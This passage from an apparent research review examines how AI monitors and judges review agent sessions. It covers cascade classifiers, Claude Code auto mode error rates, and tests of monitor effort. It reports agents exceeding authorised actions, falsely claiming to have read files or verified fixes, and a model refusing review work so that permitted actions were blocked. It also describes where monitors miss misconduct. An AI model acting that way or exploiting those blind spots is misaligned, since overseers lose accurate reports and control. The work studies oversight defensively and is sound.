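Llama's verdicts hardly changed, but only because it accepted nearly every answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most sensitive to the inserted sentences and ended up rejecting every answer, including the correct ones. For most judges, the true sentences accounted for most of the effect, so they were probably reacting more to the break in the flow than to the falsehoods.

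The position of the true sentences also mattered. When they came at the end of the trace instead of the start, Qwen3-8B passed 86.0% of answers and GPT-4o passed 39.2%, both much closer to their results with the original reasoning. If judges generally give less weight to faults near the end, a second reader could easily miss a mistake late in a long trace.

### Text that sounds reflective

Phrases that sound like careful thought can also influence a judge. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two candidate answers. This made DeepSeek models more likely to choose the second answer, although the phrase was part of neither answer and gave no information about them. The researchers suggest that the models treat the text before such a phrase as a draft and the text after it as the conclusion.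 Even without the phrase, these models tended to favour the later answer. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-R1 was right 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first.

The phrases are also weak evidence of real checking. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, wrote after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. Both often double-checked it. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, all for formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. These results are less encouraging than those of Boppana and colleagues, who found that reversals were more common when the model's answer was still unsettled. Less may have been open to change in the double-checks because the model had already given an answer.

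Models can reflect more usefully. Chen, Wu and colleagues took 62 cases where the models had failed to correct a wrong answer, and prompted them to consider what had caused the failure and how to change their approach. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers. However, the question about what caused the failure may have hinted that the answer was wrong. Since all 62 answers were wrong, the test also can't show how many right answers the models would have changed to wrong ones after the same prompt.

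### How people respond to AI explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of how an explanation's length affects people. The researchers showed 179 people answers from older language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with only a statement of confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure" (a median of nine words). Others had a short explanation (24 to 34 words) or a long one (64 to 115 words).

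People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. But the long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, both barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

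The longer explanations also contained more reasons, so this isn't strictly length bias. For an operator the result is much the same, because the added reasons made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. A smaller study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found a similar gap when 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

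A larger experiment found that seeing any reasoning mattered more than its length. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people make hiring decisions with advice from an AI. In half the rounds, participants knew a candidate's score for personality fit, which they had been told the AI couldn't see. In those rounds, the rate of agreement with the AI was 77.3% among people who saw no reasoning, 81.3% among those who saw one line of reasoning, and 81.7% among those who saw three lines leading to the same recommendation.

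So tripling the lines of reasoning made almost no difference, although it made the AI appear to work harder. Participants who saw reasoning also made less use of the personality score, which only they had. Having the score raised accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. A human reviewer who knows something about a session that the monitor doesn't, such as a verbal approval or a recent complaint, might also make too little use of it after reading the monitor's reasoning.

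Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that raw reasoning traces can be of some help. They asked people to accept or reject AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answers:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
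|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the abstract, traces made people accept more answers whether or not they were right, but in the table, acceptance increased only for right answers. The trace didn't help people reject wrong answers, which is what an operator most needs from a second reader. Arguments on both sides may have helped people reject them, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a seven-point difference could be chance.

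The same study suggests that people should be wary of traces they find convincing. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged correctly 66.7% of the time.

### Asking a model whether a trace looks thorough

An operator might try to avoid these problems by asking another model how complete the monitor's reasoning is. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested this with 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked every step as correct. They deleted steps from the middle of each solution, then asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. When they deleted 70% of the middle steps, about six steps from a typical 13-step solution, the average rating was still around 3. The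 researchers attribute this to the judges taking smooth writing as a sign that nothing was missing.

The judges did better with a narrower question. When Mittal and Arike replaced one step with a faulty version and asked whether that step followed from the ones before it, o4-mini caught 92.0% of the faults and wrongly objected to 10.4% of correct steps. When the judges had to search a whole solution, they reported a fault in 40% to 55% of the flawless solutions.

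Giving the second reader more time to reason may not solve the problem. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), reasoning models were no less prone to a set of human-like biases than matched models that didn't reason. Anchoring, the pull of a value seen beforehand, was as strong at the highest level of reasoning as with none. A small change to the prompt had more effect than additional reasoning. A second model that sees the monitor's verdict before forming its own might be similarly pulled toward that verdict, however long it reasons.

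A rating of how thorough a trace looks can therefore rise while the monitor's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Even a second reader that checks every step correctly can assess only what the monitor wrote. In the payments example, the monitor that read only one of the twelve files would pass a step-by-step check, because its reasoning about that file was sound. To discover that the monitor skipped the other eleven, the second reader would need a log of the files it opened.

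## Spending more reasoning on harder cases

Extra reasoning improves some verdicts but has no effect on others or makes them worse, so many systems now vary the amount from case to case, which is called adaptive allocation. A filter that uses little compute can select the cases that get reasoning, a trained router can predict where reasoning will help, or the model can set the amount itself after processing the case.

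Whichever method an operator uses, the length of a trace partly reflects an earlier decision about how much reasoning to spend on the case. In a system with a filter, the monitor reasons at length only about cases the filter flags as doubtful, and the other cases get no trace. A reader cannot tell from a long trace, or from the lack of one, how carefully the monitor examined the evidence.

### Two-stage monitors

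A two-stage monitor, or cascade, runs a check that takes little computation on everything and a more intensive check only on what the first one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which rejected most candidates quickly and saved its computation for the ambiguous ones. AI developers now screen for misuse this way. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm, which its Safety Reasoner then reviews. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads only to a second check. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pair does better than Flash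 alone at around a fiftieth of the cost.

Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 bad actions and 10,000 harmless ones. The filter flags 90% of the bad actions and 8% of the harmless ones. The second stage reasons about each flagged action, and blocks 95% of the bad ones it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. With these invented numbers, the result is:

| | Bad actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
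| Passed by the filter, no reasoning | 100 | 9,200 |
| Passed after reasoning | 45 | 760 |
| Blocked after reasoning | 855 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Overall recall is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the false-positive rate is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004. If the filter writes one token and the second stage writes 1,000, the monitor writes an average of 1 + 0.08 × 1,000 = 81 tokens per harmless action, compared with 1,000 if it reasoned about every action. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the second stage's error rates are measured on the actions the filter flags. Those error rates may be higher than on ordinary traffic, since the second stage may flag the same harmless actions that the filter did.

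The 100 bad actions that the filter passes never get any reasoning, so even a perfect second stage would raise recall from 85.5% to only 90%. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which has a language model check the alerts from a web security scanner, likewise points out that the cascade's recall can't exceed the scanner's.

In this example, a bad action is about 11 times as likely as a harmless one to get a trace (0.90/0.08), and about a ninth as likely to get none (0.10/0.92). If one action in 1,000 is bad overall, about one in 90 is bad among actions with a trace, and about one in 9,200 among those without. So a trace does make it more likely that an action is bad, but only because the filter selected that action. If the operator loosened the filter until it flagged 20% of harmless actions, the average number of tokens used on a harmless action would rise from 81 to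 201. The monitor would probably catch more misconduct, because more bad actions would reach the second stage, but it would examine each flagged action exactly as before.

A filter's misses can also be concentrated in one kind of case. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this with web attacks, leaving whole families of attack out of the training data. One of these was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folders a website makes public. A detection model called Jev escalated 99% of these attacks when it saw all the traffic. When a simple model based on short sequences of text chose which 20% of traffic Jev would see, the two models together escalated only 19% of the path traversal attacks. With ModernBERT, a small language model, as the filter, the figure was 79%.

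A rule-based filter trained without attack data did much better. With it, the cascade escalated at least 89% of the attacks in every omitted family. But on a set of recent exploits, the cascade escalated only 29% of the attempts to bypass a login. The rules gave 80% of those attempts a suspicion score of zero, the same as most ordinary traffic. Web requests are very different from agent sessions, but a monitor's filter could also miss an unfamiliar kind of misconduct, and reading the second stage's traces wouldn't reveal the failure.

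### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its users to approve each command or file change, and they accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a second model decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder.
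2. For most other actions, including shell commands, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It then writes a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
3. If it answers "no", the action runs. If it answers "yes", the same model reads the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully, and the new verdict replaces the old one.

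Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve something. The input to both stages also omits tool output, which might contain hostile instructions.

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage and for the whole system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
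|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

Reasoning cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, cutting them from roughly 850 to 40. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, and 4% of the data theft. The reasoning stage therefore caused more of the misses than the one-token filter did, accounting for about 10 of the 17 percentage points for overeager actions and 3.9 of the 5.7 for data theft. This follows from the design of auto mode, in which a long trace is an attempt to find out whether an alarm was false, so reasoning can release an action that the filter flagged but can't catch one that it passed.

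The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is uncertain because it represents only about nine misses out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% may be an average over several runs, since no whole number of misses out of 52 gives that percentage (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). The pattern is probably real, because it also appears in the larger synthetic set.

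These figures don't show that reasoning was the best way to reduce false alarms. Anthropic could have raised the first stage's threshold until it, too, blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Apple's experiments suggest that a classifier without reasoning sometimes catches more than one with reasoning at a strict threshold, but Anthropic doesn't report what its first stage would have caught at that threshold.

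In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request about a proposed set of code changes, as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. These errors presumably occurred in the reasoning stage, since the first stage writes nothing that would show whether it had identified the danger. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

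### Later tests of auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session with one approval request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is strong evidence that auto mode is safer than a person clicking through prompts, but weaker evidence about overeager actions, where the hard part is working out what the user authorised.

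Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The main change gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work, so most of the improvement probably came from better evidence. Anthropic has since made Claude Sonnet 5 the default classifier, so the stage-by-stage error rates from the Sonnet 4.6 version may no longer apply.

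An independent test was much less favourable. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a list of what the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's classifier, running on Sonnet 5, approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the list (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 within it (37%). Qwen Code's checker, which also has a quick first stage and a reasoning second stage, approved 28 of 35 actions beyond the list (80%) and blocked 15 of 49 within it (31%). Neither checker blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

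Careless checking does not explain all of this. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. The classifier could not have recovered such a rule by reasoning longer, because it had never seen it. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent could change and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. The starting figures differ from the first run because the classifier judged everything again. The added sentence came from the answer key, so real instructions would rarely help this much.

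They also replaced Sonnet 5 with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. However, Opus refused all 197 requests for second-stage reasoning, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134. The lower miss rate therefore does not show that the stronger model had better judgment.

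### Routing between reasoning and direct verdicts

The cases a filter selects because they look bad aren't necessarily the ones where reasoning would improve the verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helped judges far more in mathematics and coding than in safety. They built a router called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing) to predict where reasoning would help. It sends each case to the same judge, with reasoning either on or off. The judge gives a verdict either way, so a monitor built like this could still flag a session without reasoning about it.

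To collect training data, the team had a judge compare pairs of answers in both modes. They recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took, counting a direct verdict as a cost of 1. The router then learns a policy from the text of each case z. Let a be the chosen mode, r be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, c be the cost and C the budget. The aim is to:

maximise E[r(z, a)], subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

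E means the average over cases. If a verdict always takes 6 units with reasoning and 1 without, a budget of 3.5 lets the judge reason about half the cases, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5. The best policy is to reason about the half where reasoning most increases the chance of a correct verdict.

A policy like this can go over budget when the mix of cases changes. In one of the team's training sets, reasoning took 3.4 times as much compute as a direct verdict, so an average budget of twice the compute of a direct verdict would cover reasoning on about 42% of cases. In the test set, reasoning took 4.7 times as much. Reasoning on 42% of those cases would take about 2.5 times the compute of a direct verdict on average, a quarter over budget.

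RACER protects against this by planning for the worst mix of cases within a set distance of the training mix. A mix is a set of weights on the training cases, and the distance between the original weights p and new weights q is their KL divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The worst mix for accuracy gives more weight to cases that the router handles badly, and the worst mix for cost gives more weight to expensive cases. The team approximates them with these formulas, where r̄ and c̄ are averages and τ controls how pessimistic the router is:

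accuracy weight ∝ exp((r̄ − rᵢ)/τ)

cost weight ∝ exp((cᵢ − c̄)/τ)

A wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one when τ is 1, and about 7.4 times as much when τ is 0.5. Training then alternates between improving the router's score, which is worst-case accuracy minus a weight λ times worst-case cost, and adjusting λ to keep the cost under control. In the test where reasoning became more expensive, a version with only the cost protection stayed within budget but was less accurate than the others.

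The team compared RACER with three simpler routers on three benchmarks that none of them had trained on, with a budget of 4. The table gives accuracy, with the actual cost in brackets:

| Judge | RACER | M-IRT | RouteLLM-MF | RouterBench-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 72.2% (3.6) | 71.6% (3.4) | 69.4% (3.8) | 71.3% (2.6) |
| 4B | 85.8% (3.4) | 84.3% (2.7) | 84.7% (3.4) | 84.1% (2.5) |
| 8B | 90.0% (3.9) | 88.9% (3.4) | 88.2% (4.1) | 86.8% (2.6) |

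RACER was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the next best method for every judge. The comparison is fairest for the 4B judge, where RACER beat RouteLLM-MF by 1.1 points with the same compute. For the other two judges, it used somewhat more compute than the runner-up, which may explain part of its lead. It was also more accurate than choosing cases for reasoning at random. On data like its training set, it matched or beat a judge that always reasoned, with about half the compute.

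An operator would have to change RACER before using it for monitoring. Reweighting only changes how much each training case counts, so it offers no protection against kinds of misconduct missing from the training data. The objective also gives equal weight to all correct verdicts, so when misconduct is rare, the router's score barely drops if it withholds reasoning from the bad sessions. For monitoring, the objective would need to penalize a missed bad session far more than a false alarm.

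### Models that choose their own reasoning length

Many models now decide how much to reason. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude assesses each request and decides whether to think before answering, and for how long. The effort setting makes thinking more or less likely, but no level guarantees it. Adding "Please think hard before responding" to the request also encourages Claude to think.

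There is a reasonable case for trusting a model with this choice, since training can teach it to reason more often on harder problems. The model in *When2Think* (2026) used reasoning on roughly 20% of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark and over 70% of the hardest. Another, in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of problems in the same benchmark and reasoned more often on harder competitions. It was also more accurate on the problems where it skipped reasoning, which the paper takes as a sign that the model had learned to choose well. But any model that skips reasoning on easy problems would show the same difference in accuracy, even if reasoning would have helped on some of them.

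A better test is to compare verdicts on the same case with and without reasoning. *AdaGuard* (2026) did this with guard models that learn when to reason, and found that reasoning corrected more errors than it introduced at almost every point in training. One guard ended up reasoning on about 43% of cases and the other on about 50%. This selectivity depended on a particular training signal, without which the guard soon reasoned on nearly every case.

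Other models are worse at matching their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. In the *When2Think* tests, one competing model used almost the same amount of computation regardless of difficulty, another reasoned too much about easy problems, and a third reasoned too little about hard ones. Hu and colleagues describe models that keep reasoning after an instruction to answer directly, or that discard a correct answer they were given and start again. Wang distinguishes detecting that a problem is difficult from determining how much more reasoning to do. A model may detect difficulty well but allocate reasoning poorly, so that its traces are longer on harder problems but many of the longest still end in error.

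Even a model that judged difficulty perfectly could spend its reasoning on cases where it helps little. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) analysed 151 test runs and divided the percentage points of accuracy gained from reasoning by the multiple of tokens used. A gain of 5 points for five times the tokens scores 1. The type of task predicted this score better than difficulty did. Competition mathematics, where each step depends on the last, had the highest average. Hard knowledge questions scored low, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't reliably work it out. Going from high to maximum effort raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy by 2.4 points on one very hard benchmark and lowered it by 1.7 on another. A monitor could likewise spend most of its reasoning on difficult sessions that reasoning can't resolve.

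Letting a monitor choose how long to reason could be a particular problem in long reviews. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation grows. When Claude uses tools, it typically does most of its reasoning in the first request and may skip thinking when it processes the results, even at maximum effort. The guide doesn't suggest that this makes the answers worse, but a monitor that opened an agent's files one at a time could do most of its reasoning before it had read most of the evidence.

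## Testing whether a monitor's effort is real

An operator can test how carefully a monitor works without reading its traces. Most tests change one thing, such as the effort setting or a line of evidence, and check whether the verdict changes when it should. The others compare the monitor's account of its work with a record of what it did. No single test is enough, because a monitor can pass one and fail another.

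### The same cases at different effort settings

A dose-response test shows whether extra effort improves the verdicts. The operator collects sessions with known misconduct and a large number of harmless ones, then runs the monitor on all of them at two or more effort settings, with the same model and instructions. The operator sets the threshold for each setting so that the monitor always flags the same share of harmless sessions, say 1%, then compares recall, the share of misconduct sessions flagged, across settings.

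Results from hardware review show why shorter and longer reasoning should be compared at the same false-positive rate. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware modules. In each pair, one module met its specification and the other had a bug confirmed by simulation. The models saw one module at a time and judged it correct or buggy. GPT-4.1 mini normally gave its verdict first, followed by a short reason. When told to trace the circuit step by step before the verdict, its accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.8%. It wrongly rejected fewer correct modules (18.4%, down from 53.5%) but missed more bugs (14.0%, up from 2.6%). It had become less ready to call any module buggy, so part of the accuracy gain could have come from a shift in its threshold.

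The number of bad sessions matters too. Suppose recall is 70% at low effort and 80% at high effort, with n bad sessions at each setting. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is:

SE = √(0.7 × 0.3/n + 0.8 × 0.2/n)

With 200 bad sessions, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so the 10-point rise is about 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 50. With 50 bad sessions, the same rise is about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce it about one time in four.

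That formula treats the two runs as if they covered different sessions. If both settings review the same 200 sessions, the operator can pair the results and count only the sessions where the verdict changed. If high effort catches 30 sessions that low effort missed and misses 10 that low effort caught, the net gain is 20 sessions, with a standard error of about √(30 + 10) = 6.3. The rise is now 3.2 standard errors. Pairing helps because both settings catch the obvious cases and miss the hopeless ones, so those sessions add no noise to the comparison. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, about 76 would change and the rise would be back at 2.3 standard errors. With 50 sessions and the same pattern of changes, the rise is only 1.6 standard errors even with pairing, so pairing can't make up for a very small sample.

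Running each case several times is not a substitute for having more cases. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model audited 24 medical prediction models, each with a planted flaw, three times each. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The number of independent cases that such a test is worth is:

effective sample = runs / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

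Here k is the number of runs per case, and ρ measures how closely runs on the same case agree. In this study they always agreed (ρ = 1), so the 72 runs provided only as much information as 24 independent runs.

The test also needs many harmless sessions. In a set of 200, a 1% false-positive rate means two wrongly flagged sessions, so one more or fewer changes the rate by half. In a set of 10,000, it means about 100, and chance typically shifts that count by about 10, or a tenth.

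A test that finds no benefit can also mislead. In Mahmud's benchmark, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed only four bugs without extended thinking, which left almost no room for improvement, and three with it. Extended thinking also barely lengthened its output, from a median of 477 tokens to 555 on correct verdicts. Operators should therefore check token counts to confirm that the setting changed how much the model wrote. They shouldn't rely on comparing long and short traces at the same setting, because for 11 of the benchmark's 12 models, the median output was longer on wrong verdicts than on right ones.

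If recall rises, the operator knows that the higher setting works better on cases like these, but not whether the reasoning or the extra tool calls caused the improvement.

### Changing the evidence

Another test checks whether the verdict depends on the evidence. In the payments example, an operator could delete the line that sends out customers' passwords and run the monitor again. The verdict should change from "flag" to "pass". The operator could then restore the line and change something irrelevant, such as the order of two harmless file edits, and the monitor should still flag the session. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a similar test for AI-produced research, in which an auditor changes one assumption or data item at a time. If a check still passes after a change to an item that matters, the check didn't use that item.

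Both halves are necessary, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, explain. They define two measures:

- Invariance, S, is the share of irrelevant changes after which the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity, R, is the share of decisive changes after which the verdict changes.

A monitor can score perfectly on either invariance or sensitivity alone without understanding anything it reads. If it passes every session, it scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity. These scores are reversed if it changes its verdict after any edit.

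The team asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Three people labelled every edit, so the test didn't rely on another model to decide which ones mattered. On average, the judges scored 0.945 for invariance (keeping a verdict when the edit didn't matter) but only 0.319 for sensitivity (changing it when the edit did). Removing a hedge such as "may" changed 21% of verdicts, and extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5%. Much of the judges' apparent stability therefore came from not responding to changes that mattered. A monitor could well do better when the edit deletes an entire act of misconduct, which is a much larger change than deleting "may".

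A judge may not respond even to larger changes, though. For each of 493 conversations, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a model write one reply that met a medical criterion and another that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of the pairs. It is a small, fairly old model, and some of the replies may not have been true opposites.

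An operator can also remove all the relevant evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges received evidence written for other claims, so they should have answered that there wasn't enough to decide. A 9-billion-parameter judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and 27 of those verdicts were right. A 27-billion-parameter judge did so on 21 claims and was right on 17. The models may have known the answers from training. Similarly, a monitor could correctly flag a session because that type of task is often risky, without having found anything in the log.

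Irrelevant changes can be hard to make. Chen, Chen and colleagues first padded claims with phrases they had considered neutral, such as "as is well known". For 67.4% of the first 46 padded claims, most of their human readers thought the padding had changed how strong the claim was. The team eventually excluded both types of edit that altered length. If a supposedly irrelevant edit to a session log matters, a careful monitor will respond to it and look unstable.

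A monitor that responds correctly to both kinds of change has used the evidence in those cases, but it may still miss other evidence. The test also can't show whether the written reasoning contributed to the verdict. Forcing the monitor to answer before it finishes reasoning is a better way to test that.

### Planting defects in ordinary traffic

To edit evidence, an operator must already know which item is decisive. To test whether a monitor can find misconduct by itself, the operator can copy ordinary sessions, insert a known act of misconduct into a few of the copies, and return them to the stream at roughly the rate at which real misconduct occurs.

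Testing with rare planted sessions can be slow. If a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and plants one bad session per 1,000, it takes 20 days to collect 200. A monitor that reviews each session separately can't be affected by how rare bad sessions are, so the company can measure its recall faster on a set with a higher share of them. The slower test covers the whole system, including any filter and the people who read the alerts, who may become less attentive when nearly every alert is false.

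Planted defects supply something that the flag count can't. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored a company's customer-facing agents and reported no defects in a batch where people later confirmed 23. When a monitor's recall and false-positive rate are known, an operator can estimate how much misconduct there really is:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

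If a monitor with 80% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate flags 0.9% of sessions, the estimated true rate of misconduct is about 0.5%. If the false-positive rate is 0.8% instead, the estimate drops to 0.13%. When misconduct is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate therefore affects the estimate more than a moderate error in recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about content moderation. If a judge never flags anything, as in that batch, the formula can't estimate how many defects the judge missed.

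Artificial faults may be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared the two on 42 hardware designs. The real bugs were mistakes AI models had made when writing the code, and the artificial ones each changed a single operation in correct code. The 12 AI reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and the artificial one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). A swapped operator may stand out more than a mistake in code that a model wrote to look right. The best planted cases for testing a monitor are therefore probably records of real incidents, moved into new sessions.

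Four other studies suggest how to score such a test:

- Include clean cases. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a reviewer found nearly every planted defect in diagrams of arguments, but it also objected to 11 of 112 correct ones.
- Check which fault the monitor names, because it can flag a planted session for the wrong reason. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) scores the fault and the overall verdict separately.
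- Show the monitor the same step with and without the defect. *EngTrace* (2025) counts a defect as caught only if the judge flags the faulty version alone. Its four judges recognised at most about a third of 60 faults in which a step misstated a rule or formula without changing any number.
- Break the results down by location. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a reviewer found 11 of 27 defects in medical manuscripts. It caught five of six in the naming of reporting standards, but only one of five in the computer code.

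Breaking down a monitor's catch rate by where the cases were planted can reveal a gap in coverage even without a log. If a monitor catches nearly everything planted in an agent's messages and almost nothing planted in its scripts, it probably isn't reading the scripts properly. The studies used separate test sets, not live traffic, so they don't show how well monitors catch planted cases among thousands of ordinary ones.

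### Checking claims against records

If the monitor has tools, the operator can compare its report with a log of what the tools returned. Smyth and colleagues used this method to show that agents often claimed to have read files they had never opened. Eigner and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which an auditor uses the records to work out which check covered which claim, without seeing the checker's reasoning. The auditor then compares these pairings with the stated ones, and every mismatch needs an explanation.

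Reading a monitor's report alone is a poor way to test whether its effort is real. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes two failed attempts to detect false reassurance in reviews of long documents, one using a judge model and the other searching for reassuring phrases. A sentence such as "the figures are consistent" is misleading only if the figures are inconsistent, and the report alone doesn't show whether they are.

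Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked such claims in October 2026 on AITRAP, a live platform where AI agents work on problems together. A coordinating agent had announced fixes to the platform's software and marked them as verified. In ten announcements, the agent claimed a specific change to the code. Lei and Lei looked for each change in the file the agent had named, and four of the ten failed this check.

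The percentage makes the failures look more alarming than they are, since none of the four clearly shows that a fix was missing. In two cases, the fix was in a different file. In a third, it was in a file with the right name but in a directory outside the search. In the fourth, the relevant code was in the search area, and Lei and Lei couldn't reproduce the reason for their original verdict. Still, anyone who followed the announcement would have looked in the wrong place at least twice. With only ten claims, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 12% to 74%. Lei and Lei also run part of the system they checked, and they didn't test whether the fixes worked.

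Their results still support making a monitor's claims specific enough to check. "I reviewed the deployment scripts" is hard to verify, but a program can look up a named file and the line that settled the question. The lookup can also fail, as it did when it searched the wrong area, so someone should inspect the mismatches before attributing them to the monitor.

When an account of what was done conflicts with the state of the system, the state should take priority. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, build this rule into software that writes automatic checks for agents' work. For example, an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, and only the database shows whether it did. The software also tests each new check on an attempt known to be wrong, such as the starting state before the agent has done anything. If the check accepts that attempt, the software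 writes a new check. An operator could similarly test a monitor after every change by giving it a session that it must flag.

A log can confirm that a monitor opened the files it claims to have checked, but not that it understood them, since a model can open a file and overlook the line that matters.

### Auditing explanations

A monitor that flags almost everything will catch most misconduct, often for the wrong reason. An explanation audit checks whether the monitor identified the actual problem in the sessions it flagged correctly.

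Mahmud audited the explanations given for all 1,309 correct detections of buggy modules. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given the specification, both versions of the module and the output of the failed simulation. They classified each explanation as naming the real defect, naming an invented one or being too vague to tell. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation that the models had marked as invented. Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real defect, and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's did.

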